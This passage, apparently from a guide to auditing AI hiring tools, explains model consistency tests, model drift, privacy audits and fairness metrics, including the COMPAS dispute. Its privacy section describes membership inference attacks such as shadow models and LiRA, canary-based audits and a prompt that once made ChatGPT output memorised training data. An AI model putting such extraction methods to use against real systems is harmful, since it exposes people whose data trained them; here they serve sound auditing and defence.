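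Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. The students were a narrow group, but vendors who treat résumés and LinkedIn profiles as interchangeable need both to give similar results for such applicants too. Passing would have been much weaker evidence about the tools than failing was, because a tool that ranked applicants alphabetically would pass all of these tests.

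### How consistent are language models?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of chatbots that rated résumés, found that consistency varied widely between models. Employers now have much better models, but a model that scores well on a single try can still be inconsistent.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that it would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each. This measure is strict because a model that gets a question right five times out of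 six has only a one-in-three chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers to a question had to be right, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right on about 70% of questions (0.978^16), but it did so on 92.4% because it tended to fail repeatedly on the same few questions. Repeating a question would therefore reveal few of its errors, and an auditor would learn more by varying the question.

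Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday use. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, a lower share than the best models. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual errors, such as misjudging a position in an image. Such errors matter less for a tool that reads typed résumés than for one that reads scans.

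The auditor of a hiring tool could copy the design by submitting each application four times in each of four equivalent versions and counting the applicants who get the same decision all 16 times. But consistency alone is not enough. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, the model MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer every time, even after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé. The removal lowered the model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 but did not change its yes-or-no decision.

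Consistency also depends on the model's settings. When GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned less before each answer, its consistency score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. An employer who switched to this cheaper setting after the audit would be using a noticeably less reliable tool under the same name.

Rabanser and colleagues found in February 2026 that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, even as models became more capable. The newest models may be improving faster. On Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 got all 16 answers right 49.7% of the time, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so 73.7% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, however, that rankings can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge who marks the answers.

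### Why a certificate ages

An audit measures a particular model on a particular group of people, and both can change. Suppose the hiring tool is right about 95% of applicants with conventional careers and 70% of career changers. If career changers make up a fifth of applicants, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. If their share rises to half, its accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though the model is the same.

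**Concept drift** is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the true outcome. A well-written covering letter might once have indicated a careful employee. After most applicants start using AI to write their letters, good writing predicts much less, and a tool that still gives it a high score makes more mistakes. Unlike in the first example, where the applicants are different, these mistakes occur on applications that look the same as before.

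Detecting concept drift takes level 4 access, and a hiring tool's outcomes arrive late. If the employer appraises people after a year, it may use a failing tool for that long before the appraisals reveal the problem. In the meantime, the auditor can watch for changes in the applications and scores. Such changes are only warning signs, and drift can occur without them, since a covering letter can lose its value as evidence without looking any different.

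The developer may also change the model. Neither Humantic AI nor Crystal disclosed when it updated its models, so a customer could not know whether last year's audit still applied. A tool built on another company's language model can also change when that company replaces the model. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A hiring tool that relied on the older model would then have run on the newer one, even if the employer had changed nothing.

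A certificate for the hiring tool should therefore list the model version, the settings, the group of applicants and the date of the test. It should also state what would invalidate it, such as an update to the model or a fall in accuracy below the agreed limit. An expiry date alone is not enough, because the model could change the day after the audit.

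## How is privacy tested?

Privacy audits began as checks on paperwork. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes how the organisation will use the data, why this is necessary, the risks to the people concerned and how the organisation will reduce them. For the hiring tool, it would explain why the developer needs past employees' appraisals and who can open the files.

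An auditor can read such a document at access level 1. The ICO's data protection audits rely on similar evidence. Its staff check policies, interview people and spend up to three days on site. The ICO then rates each area as high, reasonable, limited or very limited assurance, according to how well the organisation's procedures keep it compliant. In 2022–23, 20% of the ICO's ratings were high and only two ratings were very limited.

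In an ICO report, "limited assurance" means that the auditor found considerable scope for improvement. An accountant could misread this rating, and the "reasonable assurance" rating above it, as describing how much work the auditor did.

An employer with good procedures for storing résumés could earn the top ICO-style rating even if its tool exposes personal data, because a model can retain parts of the résumés it was trained on. *Towards algorithm auditing* therefore separates the risks from the data, the algorithm and the interaction between them. Impact assessments and these ratings deal with the data. The main risk from the algorithm is that an outsider could copy it by studying its answers, which would mostly harm the developer. The risk from the interaction is that someone who queries the trained model could learn about the people in its training data.

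European regulators now expect evidence about this last risk. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, since its parameters may retain information about individuals. To call a model anonymous, a developer must show that there is only an insignificant chance of anyone obtaining such information by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB tells regulators to consider both document-based audits and the results of attacks on the model. Regulators may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use.

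### Was this person in the training data?

The basic attack is membership inference, in which the attacker has a person's record and tries to work out whether the developer used it for training. The answer can be sensitive even though the attacker already has the record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. Membership in the hiring tool's training data reveals that somebody once worked for the employer, which they may have left off their résumé.

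Models often behave differently on records they were trained on, for instance by giving more confident predictions. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used this difference to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target model. Because they had chosen the shadow models' training data, they could teach another program to distinguish a model's responses to records it was trained on from its responses to other records. They then applied that program to the target. On models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for the model built by Google's service and 74% for the one built by Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

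By design, the test excludes what a model reveals about people in general. If the hiring tool shows that people with long commutes resign sooner, anyone can use that pattern to make a prediction about a stranger whose record the developer never had. Shokri and colleagues point out that developers cannot prevent such inferences, because the pattern holds for the whole population.

Accuracy is a poor measure of these attacks. Suppose an attacker has the records of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the hiring tool's training data. One attack correctly flags 50% of the members and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 500 members and 9,900 other people, so fewer than one in twenty of the people it flags are members. Another attack flags only 10% of the members but wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It flags 100 members and 99 other people, so about half of the people it flags are members.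 On equal numbers of members and non-members, the first attack would be 70% accurate and the second only 55%, yet the second is a much greater threat to the people it identifies.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, recommend measuring how many training-set members an attack finds at a very low false-alarm rate. They tried a simple attack on an image classifier that guessed "member" whenever the model's loss on an image was low. The attack was 60% accurate overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident, only 48% were members, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% it found none.

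Their own attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being easier to predict than others. A record of a conventional career may get a low loss whether or not the model was trained on it. LiRA trains many shadow models, some with the record and some without, and fits a bell curve to the losses in each group. It then calculates which curve better explains the real model's loss on that record. At low false-alarm rates, LiRA found ten times as many members as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that researchers still widely regard it as the best black-box attack at such rates.

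The UCL table puts membership inference at level 3, but the attacks described here also use the true outcome, which requires level 4. Going beyond level 4 may add little, since black-box attacks are nearly as effective as those that use the model's internals, according to the 2026 paper. Limiting users' queries makes a model harder to copy, but it would not stop some of the attacks by Shokri and colleagues, which query the target only once.

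### What does differential privacy guarantee?

A developer can limit what any attack could reveal by using differential privacy. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only by one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P means probability, which comes from the random noise in training. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with an employee's record as without it. If ε is 10, a result can be about 22,000 times as likely, so the guarantee is very weak.

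The usual method is a variant of ordinary training called DP-SGD. A model learns in many small steps. At each step, DP-SGD limits how far any one record can shift the model's numbers, then adds noise. A smaller ε requires more noise and usually makes the model less accurate, so developers have a reason to choose a large ε.

An auditor should also check whether the guarantee covers a person or a single row of data. If the hiring tool's training data contain five yearly appraisals of each employee, each in its own row, and ε is 1 per row, the guarantee for each employee weakens to ε = 5. At that level, a result can be up to 148 times as likely with the employee's data as without them.

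### How an auditor can refute a privacy claim

The definition leads directly to a test. Let *S* be all the results that make an attacker answer "member". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate (TPR), the chance of saying "member" when the record is in the data. The probability on the right is the false positive rate (FPR), the chance of saying so when it is not. This gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

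Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking the natural logarithm gives the auditor's bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

Suppose the developer of the hiring tool claims that ε is 1 and δ is 0. The auditor's attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, so ε must be at least ln(10), or about 2.3. The claim is false, because with ε = 1 an attack with a 1% false positive rate could identify at most 2.7% of members.

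That calculation treats the two rates as exact, but an auditor can only estimate them. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, estimated them by training a model many times on each of two datasets. To be cautious, they used the lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and the upper limit for the false positive rate. The table applies this method to the hiring tool at 95% confidence, assuming that the attack says "member" for exactly 10% of the models trained with a certain record and 1% of those trained without it:

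| Models trained | TPR is at least | FPR is at most | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with, 100 without | 4.9% | 5.4% | No evidence against the claim |
| 1,000 with, 1,000 without | 8.2% | 1.8% | ε is at least 1.5 |
| 10,000 with, 10,000 without | 9.4% | 1.2% | ε is at least 2.0 |

The claim of ε = 1 is therefore consistent with the smallest audit but not with the other two. The number of trials also limits the lower bound on ε that even a perfect attack can establish. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that an attack that is right in all 500 trials on each dataset shows only that ε is at least 4.54, at 99% confidence.

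### Auditing in a single training run

Few developers would train a commercial model 2,000 times for an auditor. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to audit a model with a single training run by testing many records at the same time. The auditor prepares test records (canaries) and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may skip the doubtful cases. If δ is 0, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1), which is 73% when ε is 1.

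For the hiring tool, the auditor might invent 1,000 employees and guess only the 100 clearest cases. If 90 of the guesses are right, ε is at least 1.6 at 95% confidence, which refutes a claim of ε = 1. The random choice of records is essential. Earlier auditors also attacked many records in one model, but they had no proof that they could treat the results as independent.

In an experiment on an image classifier, Steinke and colleagues showed that ε was at least 1.8, while the mathematical proof showed it was at most 4. They had access to the model during training, and the canaries reduced its accuracy by less than five percentage points. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes one later version of the guessing game, in which the auditor guesses which canary in each group the developer used. This version gives better estimates.

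Auditors who see only the finished model can also get fairly close to the theoretical limit. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) tested models with a theoretical ε of 10 on two standard image datasets. They found that ε was at least 7.21 and 6.95 for models trained on 1,000 records, and at least 6.48 and 4.96 for models trained on the full datasets. However, they chose the models' starting parameters to make leaks as visible as possible. To be audited this way, a hiring tool would have to be retrained from parameters the auditor chose.

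### Why a failed attack proves little

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an attack gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the software contains a mistake. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) recommends that developers routinely run such audits to catch errors in their code. If the lower limit is far below the upper one, either the proof's limit is too high or the attack is too weak, and the auditor cannot tell which.

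Jagielski and colleagues, for example, ran a standard attack on a model trained with a cap on each record's influence but no added noise, which meant it had no privacy guarantee. The attack showed only that ε was at least 0.11. An auditor who took this as a measurement of ε would have called the model extremely private. They obtained bounds about ten times higher than earlier methods had by designing records that the cap affected less. They still considered it hopeless to anticipate every future attack, and compared their work to codebreaking, which can expose a weak cipher but cannot prove that a cipher is secure.

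The EDPB also holds that passing an anonymity test shows resistance only to the attacks in that test. An auditor whose attacks fail can therefore say little more than the accountant's "nothing has come to our attention", and should list the attacks in the report. To conclude more, the auditor needs a proof of differential privacy and checks that the software carries out the procedure in the proof.

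### Memorised text in language models

Language models can also reproduce passages from their training data. Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, recalls that getting ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it output this data. The EDPB notes that users can obtain personal data from a model by accident.

Suppose a developer adapts a language model for hiring by training it further on past résumés. An auditor can enter the opening lines of one résumé and see whether the model continues with the person's phone number. Completing a common phrase is not evidence of memorisation, because any good model would complete "I look forward to" with "hearing from you". To avoid this problem, the auditor can add a canary, a made-up record, to the training data. If the canary is an invented employee with eight random digits as a phone number,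 a model that has not memorised the number would have a one in 100 million chance of guessing it.

Canaries must be added before training, so they can't be used if the developer has bought a finished model. The auditor then has to compare records from the training data with similar records from outside it (non-members), which can be hard to find. If the outside résumés are several years newer, for example, an attack may tell the two groups apart by date rather than by membership. *PANORAMIA*, by Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, uses artificially generated records as the non-members, so the auditor doesn't need matching real ones. The generated records must be realistic, or the attack may detect that they are artificial instead of detecting membership. Later research on audits of this kind includes *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026).

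Regulators have begun to turn these methods into standard tools. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project by the French data protection authority and three partners to build a software library for privacy tests. CNIL said companies struggled to use the existing attacks because the research was scattered, the code suited experiments better than commercial systems, and there was no common framework. In early 2026, CNIL (2026) invited organisations to try the library on their own models, to test how well the models resisted memorising training data.

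CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI released the first version of PANAME, a shared library for privacy testing, in December 2026, after trials with about thirty companies. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*, it covers every step from connecting to a model to generating a report, and includes membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. The partners stress that a clean result does not rule out leaks. A shared library should at least make two auditors of the same hiring tool more likely to run the same attacks.

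### Does explaining a decision expose data?

Explanations can reveal personal data and help outsiders copy a model. *Towards algorithm auditing* lists one method that explains a decision by pointing to the most similar past cases. In a hiring tool, this could show a rejected applicant part of a former employee's record. Explanations that give a multiplier for each input reveal less about individuals but more about the tool. If the tool adds up points for 20 inputs, a competitor would need 21 well-chosen queries to work out the formula from the scores alone, but could get it from a single complete explanation.

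Explanations can also support privacy, because they show which data the tool could do without. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. The UCL group gives the example of a chart of feature importance, which is how much each input affects the model's results. Only eight of the 20 variables score above a threshold of 0.025, so the developer could drop the other 12.

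The threshold is only an illustration, and an auditor should not accept the cut based on the chart alone. An input such as a sign-language qualification, which only some jobs require, can have little effect on average but matter a great deal to a few applicants. The developer should therefore retrain the tool on the eight remaining variables and check its accuracy again, overall and for those applicants. If an employer stops collecting gender altogether, the auditor may also be unable to compare men and women.

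The UCL group warns that collecting fewer variables could make the model or its data easier to reverse-engineer. In the points-based example, a competitor would need only nine queries instead of 21.

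## How is bias measured, and what does reducing it cost?

Of the four audit targets, bias has the simplest tests, but people disagree most about what those tests prove. An auditor can compare the interview rates of men and women by dividing one by the other. However, a hiring tool can pass that test and fail another that seems just as reasonable, and often no tool could pass both.

### Where does bias come from?

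*Towards algorithm auditing* lists five sources of bias, most of them in the training data. The first is historical bias. If managers used to rate women less generously than men, a tool that learns to predict those ratings learns their prejudice too. The second is the feedback loop, in which a prediction produces data that seem to confirm it. For example, police who patrol a district because of its arrest record will make more arrests there.

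The other three concern what the data contain. Some inputs are less informative or less reliable for a minority, and the data may include too few examples from that minority to learn from. Finally, an input such as neighbourhood can act as a proxy for race even if the developer has removed race from the data.

Kazim and colleagues point out that developers can make these problems worse by choosing the model with the best overall accuracy. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of applicants. A model that is correct for 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority has an overall accuracy of 87%. A developer choosing by overall accuracy would prefer it to a model that is correct for 86% of both groups.

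Bias can also enter before anyone applies. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, note that employers usually use several tools in sequence, so later tools inherit the bias of earlier ones. If an advertising tool brings in 800 men and 200 women, and the résumé tool passes half of each group, an audit of the résumé tool finds equal treatment, but the employer still interviews 400 men and 100 women.

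### Individual and group fairness

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. The résumé experiment, which changes only the name, tests for this. It is hard to decide who counts as similar when applicants differ in more than their names, for example when one has a degree and the other has three more years of experience.

Group fairness means that some measure is equal across groups defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or race. A tool can achieve group fairness and still treat individuals differently because of that attribute. Suppose that when a man's name is changed to a woman's, five applicants lose their interviews and five others gain one. The interview rate is the same for male and female names, but the name changed the outcome for ten people.

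The UCL group further divides group fairness into equality of outcome and equality of opportunity. Equality of outcome compares how often the tool recommends members of each group. Equality of opportunity also considers which members deserved to be recommended.

### Comparing interview rates

Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified, meaning they would do the job well. From group A, a hiring tool recommends 40 of the qualified applicants and 10 of the others for interviews. From group B, it recommends 30 of the qualified applicants and 5 of the others. The interview rates are 50% for group A and 35% for group B.

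The statistical parity difference is one rate minus the other:

SPD = P(ŷ = 1 | A) − P(ŷ = 1 | B)

Here ŷ = 1 means the tool recommends an interview, and the vertical bar means "among". The result is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, where zero would be parity. The equation in *Towards algorithm auditing* has no minus sign between the two probabilities, so it reads as a ratio. This looks like a slip, because the article later sets limits of −0.1 and 0.1 on the measure, which suit a difference. A ratio equals 1 at parity and cannot be negative.

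The ratio is a separate measure, which Kazim and colleagues call "disparate impact". In the example it is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate, so the tool fails the test.

The difference and the ratio can lead to opposite conclusions about bias. If a tool selects 10% of group A and 1% of group B for interview, the difference is only 0.09, inside the limits in the UCL article, but the ratio is 0.10. If it selects 90% and 75%, the difference is 0.15, outside those limits, but the ratio is an acceptable 0.83. The ratio is the safer measure for jobs with many applicants and few interviews.

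Neither measure allows for chance. Kazim and colleagues also list a "2-SD rule", which treats a result as unfair if a group's selection rate is more than two standard deviations from the expected rate. The table shows how this test and the ratio can disagree:

| Interviewed in group A | Interviewed in group B | Ratio | Distance from expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.1 standard deviations |
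| 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

The small employer in the second row fails the four-fifths rule because of a gap that could easily be due to chance. The large employer in the third row passes, although its gap is almost certainly real. An auditor should report both the size of the gap and how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance.

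### Comparing errors

Interview rates don't measure whether the tool's recommendations were right. Measures of equality of opportunity use the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends. Group A has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, while Group B has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.1.

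The average odds difference is the average of the two gaps. Subtracting A's rates from B's gives

AOD = ½ × [(0.1 − 0.2) + (0.6 − 0.8)] = −0.15

The minus sign means the tool recommends group B less often. *Towards algorithm auditing* subtracts in the other direction, which would give +0.15, so a report has to state which group comes first. The figure matches the statistical parity difference in size because exactly half the applicants in each group are qualified. With other proportions, the two usually differ.

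Now suppose the developer changes the tool so that it recommends 20 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 5, and nothing else changes:

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants recommended | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants recommended | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Interview rate | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Statistical parity difference (A − B) | | 0.15 | 0 |
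| Ratio of interview rates | | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Average odds difference (B − A) | | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gap in true positive rates (B − A) | | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 80% | 86% | 60% |

The tool is now perfectly fair by three of the measures, but it still rejects 20 of group B's 50 qualified applicants and only 10 of group A's. The average odds difference is zero because group B's higher false positive rate cancels out its lower true positive rate.

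Equalised odds, a stricter standard, doesn't allow this cancellation, because it requires both the true positive rates and the false positive rates to match. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires only the true positive rates to match. The changed tool fails both standards. An auditor should therefore report the two gaps separately, even if the rule requires only their average.

A developer under pressure to meet a parity target might make this change. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that developers can game such tests when they use them as goals in building a model. After the interviews, the employer would find that 40% of the people it interviewed from group B were unsuitable, compared with 20% from group A. It might conclude that group B is weaker, although both groups have the same share of qualified applicants.

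### Why can't a tool satisfy every definition?

So far, half of each group has been qualified. This share is the base rate, and several definitions of fairness conflict when it differs between groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict from one equation. In the notation used here,

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × TPR

where *p* is the base rate and PPV, or precision, is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified. The equation involves no assumption about how the tool works. It follows from counting the same people in two ways.

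Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in group A are qualified and 20 of the 100 in group B are, and the tool has a precision of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.8 for both groups. In group A it recommends 40 qualified applicants. For these to be 80% of its recommendations, it must also recommend 10 of the 50 unqualified applicants, a false positive rate of 0.20. In group B it recommends 16 qualified applicants and 4 of the 80 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 0.05.

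An unqualified applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The tool could remove this difference by recommending 16 of group B's unqualified applicants instead of 4, but its precision for group B would then fall to 50%. The original tool has equal precision and equal true positive rates for both groups, but its interview rates are 50% and 20%. Their ratio is 0.40, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, and an error-free tool would have the same ratio.

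Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 0.7, 70% turn out to be qualified, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
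- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. With base rates of 50% and 20%, calibration makes the groups' average scores 0.5 and 0.2. If qualified applicants average *x* in both groups and unqualified ones average *y*, then 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.2. The only solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so every qualified applicant scores 1 and every unqualified one scores 0.

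The result applies to any way of assigning scores, so an employer cannot avoid it by replacing the tool with recruiters. But the conflict shrinks as the base rates get closer. If the base rates were 50% and 45% instead of 50% and 20%, keeping precision and the true positive rate at 0.8 for both groups would require false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.16, a gap many auditors could accept.

The mathematics also does not show that base rates actually differ. In hiring, the evidence for a difference usually comes from appraisals, which may be biased. An auditor who is told that a gap is "mathematically unavoidable" should first ask how the developer measured the base rates.

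### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known quarrel over these definitions concerned COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They then checked court and jail records for new offences over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk:

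| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend but rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended but rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the third and fourth rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that, as the last row shows, a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also well calibrated. Both sides had calculated correctly. ProPublica answered that equal precision serves judges, who are the customers, but that defendants wrongly rated as likely to reoffend see the tool very differently.

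Chouldechova showed that with these base rates and equal precision, the error rates could not have matched. Her equation also indicates how much of the gap the base rates explain. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for white defendants as for black ones, its false positive rates would still have been about 45% for black defendants and 27% for white ones. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at cut-offs higher than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

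The gap can do harm even though it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considered a sentencing rule that gives the longer of two sentences to everyone rated higher risk. If the sentences were one year and three years, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve on average about five months longer than white defendants.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This affects the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A deeper problem is that the records show arrests and charges, not crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a tool can predict arrests equally well for black and white defendants and still overstate how often black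 defendants offend.

COMPAS also shows the danger of treating everyone alike. ProPublica found that among defendants it rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A judge who read a score the same way for both sexes would have been too harsh on women. Leaving gender out of a hiring tool likewise does not guarantee that its scores mean the same for men and women.

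The parties' interests differ in hiring, much as they did in court. The employer wants high precision because interviews cost money, while a qualified applicant wants a high true positive rate. But a false positive in hiring leads to an unearned interview rather than an undeserved jail term, so the auditor should focus mainly on the gap in true positive rates.

### Bias audits of language models

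Audits of language models that read résumés mostly avoid the problem of unequal base rates. Karvonen and Marks, for example, varied only the signals of race and gender, so differences in qualifications cannot explain the gaps of up to 12 percentage points that they found.

Whether such a gap breaks the four-fifths rule depends on how many applicants the model recommends. With interview rates of 50% and 38%, the ratio is 0.76 and the model fails, but with rates of 80% and 68%, the ratio is 0.85 and it passes. An employer could therefore make a failing model pass by asking for a longer shortlist.

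Those gaps favoured Black and female candidates, so an auditor who checked only whether women's interview rate was at least 80% of men's would have missed them. Comparing the lowest rate with the highest, whichever groups they belong to, avoids this mistake.

Equal treatment also doesn't prove that a tool works. Sloane and colleagues cite tools whose makers claim they can detect trustworthiness from a video interview. If you can't tell from a face whether someone is trustworthy, equal pass rates for men and women don't make the score valid. They want auditors to record the assumptions about people behind each tool and where those assumptions come from.

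An auditor can test competence and bias together by adapting the résumé pairs that Castleman and colleagues used. The auditor writes some résumés that meet the job's requirements and some that don't, then puts names from different groups on copies of each. Because the auditor already knows which résumés qualify, they can calculate true and false positive rates for each group without waiting a year for appraisals. These rates measure whether the model assesses résumés fairly, but not whether the requirements themselves are fair.

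### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

*Towards algorithm auditing* plots the trade-off between fairness and accuracy on a chart where each dot is one configuration of an algorithm. The designer sets limits and keeps only the configurations that fall within them. In the paper's example, the statistical parity difference must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and accuracy must be at least 0.53, which leaves three configurations.

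The limits are illustrative, and an auditor who copied them would make a bad choice. An accuracy of 0.53 is barely better than a coin toss when half the applicants are qualified. In the example with equal base rates, the original tool judged 155 of the 200 applicants correctly, an accuracy of 77.5%, but its parity difference of 0.15 is outside the limits. The changed tool, which recommended 15 more of group B's unqualified applicants, has an accuracy of 70% and a parity difference of zero. An auditor using the chart would reject the original tool and accept the changed one, though the changed tool is less accurate and treats group B's qualified applicants no better.

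A better correction might not reduce accuracy. Suppose the developer lowers the cut-off for group B until the tool recommends 15 more people, of whom 8 are qualified. This is plausible because, if the scores are calibrated, an applicant who scores just below 0.6 is more likely than not to do the job well. Interview rates are now equal, overall accuracy rises slightly to 78%, and the gap in true positive rates shrinks from 20 points to 4. But the employer pays for 15 more interviews, and in the United States the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. A developer there would instead have to look for better inputs or more training data for group B, or lower the cut-off for everyone.

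Evidence from actual models is more limited than the arithmetic. When Karvonen and Marks largely removed the gaps in four language models, the models lost at most 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. That loss is small, but the test doesn't measure skill in choosing applicants. Song (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in HR recruitment systems*, reports a 32.4% improvement in statistical parity while accuracy rose by 0.024. But the hiring data were synthetic, and the method may do much worse on an employer's files.

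Reducing bias may also sacrifice less accuracy than measurements suggest, because a tool's accuracy may be measured against biased appraisals. If managers underrated ten capable women, a tool that recommends those women appears to have made ten mistakes, while a tool that repeats the managers' prejudice appears to be right.

### Can explanations help to find bias?

Explainability and fairness usually support each other. *Towards algorithm auditing* gives the example of an algorithm for mortgage applications that did not receive the applicant's sex. Separate charts of feature importance for men and women showed that income and loan size mattered considerably more for women.

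The UCL group also measures how much each input contributes to the bias. The auditor shuffles the values of one input among the applicants, so that it no longer carries information about them, and recalculates the gap between groups. If shuffling the record of career breaks halves the gap in interview rates and barely affects accuracy, the developer has a good reason to remove that input. An input that greatly improves accuracy but contributes little to the gap should stay.

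Correcting bias can make a tool harder to explain. If a developer transforms the inputs so that nobody can infer gender from them, "years of experience" becomes a number with no plain meaning. The auditor should then retest both the tool's explanations and its bias.

### The need for sensitive data

To measure bias, an auditor needs information such as applicants' race, disability and religion. Applicants are often reluctant to give this information to an employer, and privacy rules protect it most strictly. *Towards algorithm auditing* acknowledges that more privacy is likely to reduce fairness.

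Guessing applicants' groups is a poor substitute for knowing them, because wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose an auditor infers each applicant's group from their name and is wrong one time in five. In the example with 100 applicants in each group and interview rates of 50% and 35%, the auditor's "group A" would contain 80 people from A and 20 from B. Its interview rate would be 47%, and the rate for "group B" would be 38%. The ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.81, and the tool would pass the four-fifths rule because of the auditor's mistakes.

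A safer arrangement is to ask applicants for the information separately, keep it from the recruiters and the tool, and let only the auditor link it to their applications. Some applicants will decline, and the auditor should report how many, because they may differ from those who answer.

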